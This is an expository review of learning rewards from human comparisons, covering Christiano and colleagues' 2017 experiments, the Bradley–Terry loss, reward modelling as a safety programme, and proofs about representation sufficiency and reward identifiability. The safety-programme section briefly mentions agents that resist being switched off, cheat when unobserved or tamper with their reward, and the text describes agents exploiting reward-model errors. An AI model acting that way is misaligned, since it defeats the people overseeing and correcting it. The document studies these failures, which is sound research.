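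Wilson and colleagues asked for comparisons of short segments instead of whole runs. Both segments in a pair started from the same state and usually lasted ten or twenty steps. Their method assumed that the expert had a target policy and would usually pick the segment closer to what that policy would do, making more errors when the two were about equally close. In the mountain car task, 50 carefully chosen questions worked as well as more than 500 random ones, but choosing carefully helped little on two of the other three tasks. A program gave these answers too, using the same error model that the method assumed.

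The 2014 system of Akrour and colleagues also allowed for user error. It assumed that a user can err only when two runs are close in value, and a parameter set how close. In a grid world of 25 states, simulated users made more mistakes when the system underestimated their competence, whatever their real competence was. A system that assumed a more competent user learned faster and so showed runs that were easier to tell apart. The error rate therefore depends partly on which runs the user is asked to compare, which complicates measuring it as a fixed trait of the person.

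### Acting, comparing and fitting

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the same basic approach to much larger tasks: simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and Atari games seen as images. The paper describes the features in Akrour's work as hand-coded, which is not quite accurate for APRIL, whose clusters came from the data. But a weighted sum over clusters would hardly be adequate for Atari, so the reward model was a deep network, $\hat r(o,a)$, which takes an observation and an action and outputs a reward.

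Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the sum of predicted rewards.
2. A program cuts pairs of segments out of the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person, who compares them.
3. Supervised learning adjusts $\hat r$ to fit the comparisons collected so far.

The reward model scores every step, so the agent never waits for a person to judge each action. But the reward keeps changing while the agent learns from it, so Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly and had coped well with changing rewards in other work. On Atari, people first compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained agent. They then kept comparing clips during training, at a rate that fell to about half its starting value after five million frames.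 The reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that those about new behaviour carried enough weight.

Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The person could choose either clip, call a tie, or press "can't tell", which made the program discard the pair. Contractors did most of the comparing and took three to five seconds per answer. For the games, they were told to play for five minutes first, then pick the clip in which better things happened, ignoring how the agent had got into its situation. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of the time working out what they were looking at.

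The experimenters also had to remove hints about the goal from the environment itself. They covered the score on the Atari screen with a black rectangle. The standard robot tasks end when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad, so they replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To fit $\hat r$, the program needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way of estimating scores from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Here the "players" are segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, and the rating of a segment is its predicted return, $\hat R_i=\sum_t \hat r(o^i_t,a^i_t)$,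 without discounting. The probability that the person prefers the first is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1}+e^{\hat R_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R_1-\hat R_2)}}$$

Only the difference in returns matters. The loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the answers:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum\Big(\mu_1\log\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]+\mu_2\log\hat P[\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1]\Big)$$

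The sum is over all comparisons. If the person chose the first segment, $\mu_1=1$ and $\mu_2=0$. If they chose the second, $\mu_1=0$ and $\mu_2=1$. For a tie, both are one half.

Suppose the robot pulls the drawer open in the first clip and rests its hand on the handle in the second, and the current reward model gives these clips returns of 2.0 and 1.0. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is $1/(1+e^{-1})=0.731$. The loss is $-\log 0.731=0.313$ if the person chooses the first clip and $-\log 0.269=1.313$ if they choose the second. Training changes the network's weights to make the person's choice more probable. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference in returns has a magnitude equal to the probability the model gave to the clip the person did not choose, which is 0.269 if they choose the first clip and 0.731 if they choose the second. If the returns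 differed by 3 instead of 1 and the person chose the clip with the higher return, this magnitude would be only 0.047, so the model learns little from comparisons it already predicts well.

A tie pulls the two returns together, because its loss is lowest when they are equal.

One comparison constrains only the two sums and doesn't show which steps account for the first clip's total of 2.0. The network has to learn this from many clips with overlapping content. If people consistently prefer clips in which the drawer moves, giving a high reward to the steps in which it moves lowers the loss. The loss would fall just as much if the network rewarded something that always accompanies the moving drawer, such as a closed gripper. Comparisons of equally long clips also can't fix the zero point of the reward, since adding 5 to every step's reward leaves the differences between the clips' sums unchanged.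 Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation.

The formula was adjusted to treat 10 percent of answers as random, because people sometimes press the wrong key or look away, however obvious the better clip is. In the drawer example, this changes the probability of preferring the first clip from 0.731 to $0.9\times0.731+0.1\times0.5=0.708$. The table shows the full effect.

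| Person's answer | Loss, plain model | Loss with 10% allowance |
|---|---|---|
| first clip | 0.313 | 0.345 |
| second clip | 1.313 | 1.231 |
| tie | 0.813 | 0.788 |

The allowance changes little here, but it matters a lot when the gap between the returns is large. Suppose the returns differ by 10 and the person picks the worse clip by accident. Under the plain model, this answer has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so its loss is 10 and it pushes the returns together with almost the greatest possible strength. With the allowance, the loss is about 3 and the push is less than a thousandth as strong, so a few slips no longer distort an otherwise correct reward model.

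### Several reward models and the choice of questions

Christiano and colleagues usually trained three reward models at once, rescaled each model's outputs, and averaged the results. Each model trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. For each model, they held out about 37 percent of the data to check whether it had memorised the comparisons it was trained on, and they adjusted a penalty on large network weights accordingly.

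The program also used the differences between the models to choose which questions to ask. It drew about ten times as many pairs of segments as it needed, had each model predict the person's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the three models give the first clip probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, an answer will show that at least one of them is wrong. If all three give 0.5, they may all be rating the clips as equally good, and the question is less useful. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ideally, they write, the program would estimate how useful each answer would be to the learner, which is closer to the approach tried in APRIL on small problems.

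### What the method achieved in 2017

Most of the experiments used tasks with a known reward that was hidden from the agent. They compared training with human answers, with answers from a synthetic labeller that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and with the true reward itself.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained from 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained with the true reward. Human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as synthetic ones, depending on the task. With 1,400 synthetic answers, agents did slightly better on average than those trained with the true reward. This is surprising because the synthetic answers contain no information that the true reward lacks. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped because it rewarded behaviour that usually came before success.

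Human comparisons did best on the Ant task, in which a four-legged robot must move to the right. They clearly beat synthetic comparisons there, apparently because the instructions told people to prioritize standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. Part of the gain therefore came from the instructions, so the experiment still involved some reward design by hand.

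Atari was harder. People answered 5,500 questions on each of seven games.

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | 3,300 synthetic answers matched or came close to the true reward |
| Seaquest | synthetic answers came near the true reward, but more slowly |
| Qbert | synthetic answers came near it eventually; with human answers the agent never passed the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | substantial improvement, but synthetic answers never matched the true reward |
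| Enduro | human answers beat the same algorithm trained on the true reward |

Enduro is a driving game that rewards overtaking. An agent that steers at random almost never overtakes, so it can learn very little from the true reward. People rewarded any progress towards passing another car, which provided a shaping reward without anyone having to write one. In Qbert, where a character hops around a pyramid of blocks and changes their colours, a clip of under two seconds can be confusing. On most games, agents trained on human answers did about as well as those trained on synthetic answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as those trained on 40 percent fewer synthetic answers. Human error, disagreements between contractors or the uneven pace at which they worked may explain this.

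These comparisons are only suggestive. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, while the others are averages of several runs. One of the researchers gave the human answers for two of the eight robot tasks.

A reward model saves human effort because people judge only a small part of the agent's experience. In a 50-million-step Atari run, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover about half a percent of that experience. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but used less than ten times as much human time, because their clips were short.

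The method is mainly useful for tasks without a known reward. The researchers used 900 questions to train the backflip, 800 to train a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to train an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars. They answered all these questions themselves. The Enduro agent stayed almost exactly level for much of the time, but changes in the background confused it.

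### Endless rallies in Pong

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. The most instructive change was to collect all the comparisons at the start of training rather than throughout it. In Pong, a table-tennis game in which a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, so its rallies repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely.

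A plausible explanation is that a beginner's clips show many missed balls and few winning shots. A reward model can learn from them that missing is bad but almost nothing about winning. Once the agent stops missing, it spends its time in long rallies, which the early clips did not cover, and no one is comparing new clips to teach the model that an endless rally is worth less than a point.

The synthetic labeller gave all the answers in this experiment, and each was correct for the clips it concerned, so human error cannot be the cause. A reward model can therefore mislead an agent even when the judge is perfect, if the judge saw only early behaviour. Asking questions throughout training helps because each new policy produces new clips to compare. But this works only while someone is still answering, and an agent that keeps optimising against a fixed reward model has the same problem as the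 Pong agent. Many later experiments on overoptimisation have studied how far such optimisation can go before the true reward falls.

The other changes had less consistent effects. In the robot tasks, fitting the model to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to the true numerical return of each clip, probably because the rewards varied widely in size. On Atari, where the experimenters had reduced each reward roughly to its sign, neither approach was consistently better. In the robot tasks, comparing clips also worked much better than comparing the same number of single frames.

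### Reward modelling as a safety programme

The following year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed the method as a route to safe AI in general. The goal is to create agents that behave as the user intends. The reward model learns what to achieve, and the policy learns how to achieve it. If people can understand the reward model, they can check the agent's aim separately from its skill. A better learning algorithm can replace the old one in the same set-up. The user only has to judge outcomes, whereas Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers had to work out which moves would lead to them.

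The aim was to address a whole class of safety problems at once, including agents that resist being switched off, cause needless damage or cheat when nobody is watching. Leike and colleagues give a short proof that a suitable reward exists. Let $H$ be the set of all histories (sequences of observations and actions) in which the agent behaves as it should. If $H$ is not empty, a reward given every few steps, but only while the history belongs to $H$, makes good behaviour optimal. The proof is correct but, as they acknowledge, of limited practical use, because a network still has to represent that reward and learn it from a realistic amount of feedback. The reward in the proof also depends on the entire history. The Atari reward models of 2017 received only the last four frames, so they could not have penalised an agent for something it did a minute earlier.

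The programme rests on two stated assumptions. The first is that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues argue that most people learn what others want, and that neural networks already learn vague concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from labelled examples. They concede that networks do badly on inputs unlike their training data and that small, deliberate changes to an input can cause errors, but they don't think this contradicts the assumption.

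High average accuracy does not seem enough for a reward model if the agent can find the exceptions. A classifier of cats and dogs is usually given ordinary photographs, whereas an agent searches for whatever the reward model scores highly, including its mistakes. Leike and colleagues write that perhaps the greatest weakness of the approach is uncertainty about whether better reward models can overcome this problem in practice. They distinguish it from tampering, in which the agent interferes with the feedback or the code that computes the reward. More accurate rewards would not prevent tampering; that requires secure software and hardware.

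Their second assumption is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. The backflip is one example. They also appeal to a widely held belief in computer science that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check. For instance, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take a very long time, but checking a given trip is quick. They acknowledge that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as answering it, but reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to evaluate than to produce.

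Easy judgements are useful only if they are also accurate, and judging a clip is less reliable than checking a round trip. The checker sees every step and follows an exact rule, while a person watching a clip sees only part of the situation and goes by impression. When the robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, people found the outcome very easy to judge but judged it wrongly.

Some outcomes are too long or too technical for anyone to judge unaided. For these, Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help the user evaluate the next one. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, one assistant might summarise the plot and another check the grammar, and the user would judge the novel with their help. Each assistant also learns its task through reward modelling. The evaluation has to cover every aspect of the task, because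 the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody evaluates. It was an open question whether small errors by the assistants would grow from one stage to the next, and Leike and colleagues said that success was not guaranteed. They considered only one agent and one user, and set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow.

Yu and colleagues list some later methods in which a language model or a model that handles both images and text, rather than a person, compares the segments.

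### What the method assumes of the person

When people do the comparing, the Bradley–Terry loss recovers what they want only if several things are true of them:

- They have a single reward in mind, and it stays the same. The loss treats all the answers as coming from one judge, although several contractors often worked on the same run and each of them could change their mind as the agent improved. Akrour and colleagues allowed in 2014 for a user whose competence changes, partly because the task or the user's preferences might change too.
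- They value a clip by adding up the rewards of its steps. The order of events then makes no difference, nor does what the clip seems likely to lead to. The contractors' instructions pushed them in this direction by telling them to judge only what they saw happen. Without such instructions people may choose differently, and researchers have proposed rival models of how they do.
- They can see everything that their reward depends on. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large motor forces from the robot tasks because the forces do not show in a video. This made the test fair, but a real robot's owner may well care about wear on the motors.
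- They make fewer errors as the difference in return grows, at exactly the rate given by the logistic formula, down to a floor of 5 percent (half of the random answers). Qbert suggests that errors also depend on how hard a clip is to follow, which may have little to do with how much better one clip is than the other.

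## Proofs about what a reward-free representation keeps and loses

A reward model that takes a learned representation as input, instead of the raw observation, cannot use information the encoder has dropped. Suppose a small screw sometimes lies on the drawer's rail, and the owner wants the robot to remove it before closing the drawer, but the encoder produces the same vector whether or not the screw is there, so $\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)$. A reward model $\hat r(\phi(s))$ must then give both states the same reward. If a person compares two clips that differ only in the screw, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a probability of one half, with a loss of $\log 2=0.693$, and collecting more comparisons does not lower the loss on such pairs.

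This argument holds for any person and any type of reward model, but only if the two vectors are exactly equal, which is rare for an encoder with continuous outputs. If the vectors differ very slightly, the representation keeps the information, but the reward model has to turn a tiny difference in its input into a large difference in reward, and may need many more comparisons to learn this.

Training by reconstruction makes such a merger likely when the object is small. If a screw covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 by 64 image and brightness runs from 0 to 1, leaving the screw out of the rebuilt image adds at most about 0.001 to the mean squared error, which is averaged over all the pixels. Ignoring changes in the room's lighting adds about as much error if they shift every pixel by about 0.03.

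### What makes a representation sufficient

Some mergers do no harm. An encoder can give the same vector to a scene with a red car outside the window and a scene with a blue one, as long as nobody's reward depends on the car. A representation is sufficient if an agent can both express the best policy using it and learn that policy from it. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, separate these two requirements. A representation is $\pi^*$-sufficient if any two states with the same representation have the same best policy. It is $Q^*$-sufficient if they also have the same best achievable return after every action:

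$$\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)\;\Rightarrow\; Q^*_r(s_1,a)=Q^*_r(s_2,a)\quad\text{for every action } a \text{ and every reward } r \text{ in a chosen set}$$

The second condition, $Q^*$-sufficiency, is stricter. For example, a robot might be able to go to either of two drawers, one with a tool inside and one empty, and be rewarded after pulling open the one with the tool. Pulling is the best action at both drawers, so if an encoder merges "at the left drawer" with "at the right drawer", the robot can still follow the best policy, which is to go to the drawer with the tool and pull. But an agent that learns by estimating returns will give the two drawers the same value, so it has no reason to prefer either. $Q^*$-sufficiency rules out this merging and guarantees that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates these returns, eventually finds the best policy, though not necessarily in a reasonable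 time.

Sufficiency also depends on the set of rewards. A representation that omits the screw is sufficient for an owner who only wants the drawer open. Designers who train an encoder before anyone has chosen a reward want it to be sufficient for every possible reward.

### Which training objectives guarantee it

Rakelly and colleagues studied idealised versions of three common training objectives, expressed as mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For example, an accurate report of a fair coin flip shares one bit of information with the flip. The forward objective maximises the information that the current representation and the action give about the next representation. The state-only objective does the same without the action, as in contrastive learning from video. The inverse objective maximises the information that two successive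 representations give about the action between them.

The proofs assume that the data contain every state and action and that the networks fit the data perfectly. An objective that fails under these ideal conditions cannot be relied on with worse data.

The forward objective is provably $Q^*$-sufficient for every reward that depends only on the state. The full state is one of the representations that maximise forward information, so any other maximiser, combined with the action, must predict the next state equally well. Later events depend on the present only through the next state, so the representation also predicts every later reward as well as the full state does. Two states that share a representation must therefore have the same return after each action.

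The theorem's guarantee can fail when the reward depends on the action as well as the state. Suppose a lamp turns red or green at random at each step, and the agent earns a reward for pressing the button of the same colour. The lamp's colour gives no information about what happens next, so an encoder can drop it and still maximise the forward objective. The agent then has to guess which button to press. The reward models of Christiano and colleagues take the action as an input, so the theorem covers them only when the learned reward depends on the state alone.

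For the state-only objective, Rakelly and colleagues give a counterexample with four states and two actions. Two of the states have the same two successors, only one of which is rewarding, and reaching it takes a different action from each state. If the agent that collected the data chose both actions equally often, each state led to each successor half the time. Knowing which of the two states the agent is in then doesn't help predict the next state, so the encoder can merge them. An agent that uses the merged representation can't choose a different action in each state, so it gets a return of 0.5 instead of 1.

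The inverse objective fails in another small environment. Two states again need different actions to reach a reward, but all their successors are different. The successor alone then shows which action the agent took, so the encoder can merge the starting states without losing information about the action. The return again falls from 1 to 0.5. Requiring the representation to predict the immediate reward doesn't help, because the two starting states have the same immediate reward.

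To see whether trained networks fail in the same way, Rakelly and colleagues used a video game in which a paddle moves left or right to catch falling fruit. They trained each encoder on 50,000 random transitions, froze it and trained an agent on its output. The agent doesn't control the fruit, so an encoder can satisfy the inverse objective without representing it. A separate network could not accurately recover the fruit's position from the inverse representation, and the agent learned more slowly and ended with a lower return. In a second version of the game, the paddle became a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A single action sets the gripper, so its current position gives no information about its next one. A network given the state-only representation did about as well as chance at telling whether the gripper was open. The forward objective worked in both games.

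The inverse encoder failed partly because Rakelly and colleagues penalised the total information it kept. They added the penalty because an unpenalised network might preserve the whole image, including the fruit. The experiment therefore shows that the inverse objective does not ensure that the encoder keeps information about the fruit, though an encoder with spare capacity may still do so. The state-only encoder lost information about the gripper without any such penalty.

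In another test, they trained agents to match nearly optimal return estimates directly. Good and bad encoders had about the same error in these estimates, but the bad encoders still led to worse policies. They suggest that small errors in a few states can change what the agent does, which makes average prediction error a poor test of sufficiency.

The forward objective still keeps predictable traffic, and Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no smaller representation is sufficient for every reward. A real network has limited capacity, and representing traffic can use it up.

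### Learning from video without recorded actions

In *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) asked what an encoder can learn from video, which contains observations but no actions or rewards. They started from a block Markov decision process (block MDP) with finitely many states, in which each observation can come from only one state, so a camera image may flicker but always contains enough information to identify the state. An exogenous block MDP adds exogenous noise, such as a passing car, which changes over time by its own rules and affects neither the state nor the reward. Misra and colleagues treat random flicker separately because, unlike the car's movement, it is independent from one moment to the next.

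Misra and colleagues proved that two video-only methods work when there is no exogenous noise: forward prediction of later observations, and temporal contrast, which trains a network to tell real pairs of observations from mismatched ones. The encoder's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of videos. The theorem assumes a positive "margin", which means that any two states lead to different futures in the video. It is therefore consistent with the failure of Rakelly and colleagues' state-only objective, because the two merged states in their counterexample have identical futures. Two states that differ only in whether the gripper is open also have identical futures. Misra and colleagues argue that the margin is positive in almost all navigation tasks, because the agent can usually reach some place from one position but not from another in the same number of steps.

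The theorem is little help in estimating how much video is enough in practice. With ten states, ten steps, a margin of 0.5 and a probability of at least 5 percent for each state, its bound guarantees an error below 10 percent only after more than $10^{19}$ videos. Real training presumably needs far fewer. The result is valuable because the number of videos required grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the size of the problem.

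Exogenous noise removes this guarantee. Suppose a video shows 25 identical drawers, one controlled by the robot and the rest by other machines. Each of the other drawers switches between open and closed with probability one third, and the recorded robot acts so that its own drawer does the same. No amount of video can then show which drawer is the robot's. The encoder has to record all 25 drawers, which takes $2^{25}$ different outputs, or risk losing the robot's drawer, the only one that matters.

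By the general theorem, for any shortfall $\varepsilon$, if a video-only method produces an encoder with at most $2^{1/(4\varepsilon)-1}$ possible outputs, there is an environment in which the final policy's return is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best return. This holds however much video the encoder trains on and however long the agent practises afterwards. For a shortfall of 0.01 when the best return is 1, the theorem covers encoders with up to $2^{24}$ (about 17 million) possible outputs, even though the agent needs to distinguish only two states at each step. An algorithm that sees the actions can learn the same environments efficiently.

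This is a worst case, and two conditions limit where it applies. First, the theorem counts distinct outputs, which suits an encoder that assigns observations to discrete categories. A dense vector of 25 components can hold all 25 drawers, and an agent could later learn by trial which component its actions change. The problem returns if the background has more detail than the vector can hold. Second, the theorem assumes a frozen encoder, so it does not apply if the designers keep training the encoder once the agent starts to act.

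### An example with two states and two noise values

The theorem applies equally to all video-only methods, but Misra and colleagues also give a small example in which forward prediction resists noise better than temporal contrast. The state $s$ and the noise $\xi$ are each 0 or 1, chosen at random. The agent takes one action and earns a reward of 1 if the state stays the same. The action that keeps it the same depends on $s$, so an agent that knows only $\xi$ has to guess and earns 0.5 on average. In the recorded data, the state always flips because the agent always takes the other action, and the noise always flips too.

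An observation consists of $m+2$ bits. One equals $s$ and one equals the noise $\xi$. Of the other $m$ bits, $l$ are copies of $\xi$ and $m-l$ are copies of $s$, each correct 80 percent of the time. With a larger $l$, more of the observation is noise. The encoder can output only one bit, so training determines whether it encodes $s$ or $\xi$.

With forward prediction, an encoder that outputs $s$ can predict the next state and the distribution of its copies, but not the bits that depend on the noise. The exact bit for $\xi$ adds $\ln 2=0.693$ to the loss and each unreliable copy of $\xi$ adds 0.193, so the loss is $0.693+0.193\,l$ above the best possible. An encoder that outputs $\xi$ cannot predict the bits that depend on the state, and its loss is $0.693+0.193\,(m-l)$ above the best possible. The table gives both values for $m=10$.

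| Copies of the noise, $l$ | Extra loss if the encoder keeps the state | Extra loss if it keeps the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.04 |
| 5 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 7 | 2.04 | 1.27 |

Forward prediction selects the right encoder whenever $l<m/2$, but temporal contrast does not favor either encoder at any value of $l$. The state and noise bits each flip in every real pair and in half of the mismatched pairs. Either bit therefore gives the network the same evidence about whether a pair is real, and the best possible squared error is $1/6$ with either encoder. The number of pixels a bit fills makes no difference, because the network only has to decide whether the pair is real.

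Misra and colleagues saw the same pattern when they drew moving diamonds over the images of simple games. Temporal contrast failed completely in the grid game, while forward prediction got worse as the diamonds grew larger or more numerous. But forward prediction resists such distractions because its error is counted over pixels. It keeps an agent that fills most of the changing part of the image, and would lose the 4-pixel screw as easily as reconstruction does.

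### Recorded actions

Recorded actions restore the guarantee most directly. Among the 25 drawers, only the robot's own drawer helps a network predict the robot's actions, so an encoder trained to predict them can drop the others. ACRO, one such method, did best on every task Misra and colleagues tested.

Rakelly and colleagues showed that predicting actions can lose the falling fruit, which seems to conflict with this result. The results differ because an exogenous block MDP assumes that the reward does not depend on anything the agent cannot influence. The agent cannot influence the falling fruit, but the reward depends on it. The same is true of a traffic light in front of a self-driving car, another of their examples. Whether something counts as noise therefore depends on what the person wants, which nobody has specified when the encoder is trained. This is probably the theory's most serious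 weakness for a method meant mainly to serve rewards chosen later.

The condition is easy to meet for data from a robot, because robots can log their own actions, but it is much harder to meet at scale. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* that collecting labelled robot data usually takes extensive remote operation by experts, careful selection and repeated calibration. Ordinary videos of people have no action labels.

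One popular response is to have a network generate the labels. A latent action model compresses the change between two frames into a short code, and a second network uses this code and the first frame to rebuild the second frame. Lee and colleagues studied a linear version. They proved that if the noise varies in every direction of the observation space, every lowest-loss solution has a code that depends on the next frame's noise. This is because rebuilding the frame requires the new noise, which the second network can get only from the code. They also split the average size of the disturbance into two factors, how often the noise changes and how strongly the encoder responds when it does. Designers usually cannot control the first, but they can reduce the second by choosing a less sensitive image encoder. A few true action labels also help, because they push the code to be the same for the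 same action against different backgrounds.

### Independence and coverage

The proofs require that actions do not affect the noise and that the recorded agent does not react to it. The first condition is plausible for traffic seen through a window but less so for people in the same room, who may step out of the robot's way. Misra and colleagues defend the second by saying that a person playing a game is unlikely to turn left because leaves are moving in the background. This is reasonable for leaves, but a person operating a robot may well pause when a colleague walks past, and the colleague's movement then helps predict the action.

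*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) tested what happens when this assumption fails. It applied AC-State, a method that predicts actions from observations several steps apart, to recordings of agents whose movements depended partly on the state and partly on a noise variable. AC-State could learn to ignore the noise only if the recorded actions did not depend on it. Action labels are therefore not enough if the noise influenced the actions. The paper points to a variant for small environments that collects its own data while it learns, so it can choose actions that do not depend on the noise.

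Coverage means that every state the agent could reach appears in the data with at least some minimum probability. Misra and colleagues expect this to hold for games, since people stream many hours of play. But in their bound, if the rarest state becomes ten times rarer, the same guarantee requires 10,000 times as many videos. States that people avoid, such as a drawer pulled off its rails, may be missing from the data, and these can be the ones an owner cares about most.

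### Two agents instead of action labels

Some video-only learning becomes possible again if two agents behave differently. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2025), in *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets*, observe that the things an agent controls change differently in videos of different agents, while the background behaves the same way. In the simplest case, they train a network to guess which agent a frame came from. Suppose one robot opens the drawer in 80 percent of its videos and another in 30 percent, with the same traffic outside. The best guess is the first robot when the drawer is open and the second when it is closed, which is correct 75 percent of the time. The network has to detect the drawer to make this guess, and the traffic doesn't help.

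Their full algorithm, CRAFT, extends this to longer sequences. They prove that the amount of data it needs does not directly depend on how complex the noise is. The two agents must differ sufficiently in every state, both must contribute enough data, and the controllable part of the environment must be deterministic. The noise must also have the same distribution in both sets of videos. If one robot worked by day and the other by night, the network could tell them apart by the light alone. Levine and colleagues tested CRAFT only on a toy problem, so it is stronger evidence that video contains the missing information than that a practical method can extract it.

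### When observations hide part of the state

All these results assume that the encoder's input identifies everything relevant about the state. Under partial observability, a single image may not show how stiff the drawer is, although a few earlier pulls might. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) divides sufficiency in this setting into two parts. A representation has observation sufficiency if it keeps all the information that recent observations contain about the hidden condition (here, the stiffness). It has weak control sufficiency if it supports the best return on average over the conditions it merges. The paper proves that the two together give the strong form, with no averaging over different conditions, if recent observations identify the hidden condition without error, which a few pulls would rarely do for stiffness.

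Learning from rewards can give guarantees under partial observability, at least in simple systems. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) considers systems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise, where the controller receives only partial measurements. It proves that two methods that learn a representation by predicting costs can find a good controller from a finite amount of data collected in a single run of the system. It also notes that in one of these methods, which resembles the game-playing program MuZero, rotating the representation can leave the predicted costs unchanged, so the learned coordinates may not match from one step to the next. Both methods need recorded costs to train the encoder, so they cannot learn a representation before someone has chosen the system's task.

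## Proofs about what comparisons reveal of a person's reward

An agent whose encoder discards nothing must still learn its reward from comparisons. If a person answered unlimited comparisons, saw everything and chose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, their answers would reveal enough to determine the best policy. Real people meet none of these conditions exactly, so theorists have removed them one at a time and worked out what a reward model then learns.

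### When the person sees everything

A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt. Suppose a person compares the same two trajectories over and over, and each time prefers the first with the Bradley–Terry probability $P$. The share of first choices settles at $P$. The logistic function has an inverse, so this share gives the difference between the two returns:

$$G_1-G_2=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

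If a person prefers one trajectory to another 73.1 percent of the time, its return is higher by 1, and if they prefer it 88.1 percent of the time, its return is higher by 2. Comparing every trajectory with one reference trajectory therefore gives all the returns, up to one unknown constant. The constant adds the same amount to every policy's expected return, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved this for environments with finitely many states in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

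The reward for each step may still be unknown. Suppose every attempt starts with the robot's hand away from the drawer, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and nothing more happens once the drawer is open. The table gives two possible rewards.

| Step | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| hand moves to the handle | 0 | 0.9 |
| hand pulls the drawer open | 1 | 0 |
| hand keeps holding the handle | 0 | −0.1 |
| hand lets go of the handle | 0 | −1 |

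A robot that grasps the handle and then opens the drawer has a return of $0+0.9\times1=0.9$ under reward A and $0.9+0.9\times0=0.9$ under reward B. A robot that grasps the handle and holds it forever gets 0 under both, because the small penalties in reward B add up to 0.9 and cancel the 0.9 for grasping. Every trajectory has the same return under both rewards. Reward B is reward A plus potential-based shaping: a step from $s$ to $s'$ gains an extra $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is 1 on the handle and 0 elsewhere. Over a whole trajectory, these terms cancel, apart from the value of $\Phi$ at the start.

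Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons of whole trajectories leave undetermined only both this ambiguity, with $\Phi$ equal at all starting states, and the rewards of steps that the agent can never reach. Reward B ranks all policies as reward A does, so an agent loses nothing by learning B instead. But someone who inspected the reward model to check the agent's aim would conclude that the owner cares about grasping handles.

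Comparisons of shorter segments can distinguish reward A from reward B. If a person compares a clip of the hand reaching the handle with a clip of the hand pulling the drawer open, they will usually prefer the second under reward A and the first under reward B. Comparisons of segments of every length, starting from any state, determine the reward of every possible step. These include comparisons with an empty segment in which nothing happens, which would be strange to show a person. Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the zero point of the reward. This is harmless if all attempts last equally long, but if the robot can end an attempt early, the zero point may determine whether it should.

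Reward models for language models have a similar ambiguity, because people usually compare two answers to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that these comparisons identify only differences in reward. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change any predicted choice, so these comparisons give no basis for comparing scores between prompts.

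### Why the person's mistakes matter

The inversion works only because people make mistakes. Suppose a gentle pull always leaves the drawer half open, while a hard pull opens it fully half the time and breaks it the other half. A person who never makes mistakes when comparing these outcomes reveals only that broken is worst and fully open is best, which isn't enough to determine which pull is better. If broken, half open and fully open are worth 0, 1 and 3, the hard pull is better, with an average of 1.5 against 1. If they are worth 0, 2 and 3, the gentle pull is better, with 2 against 1.5.

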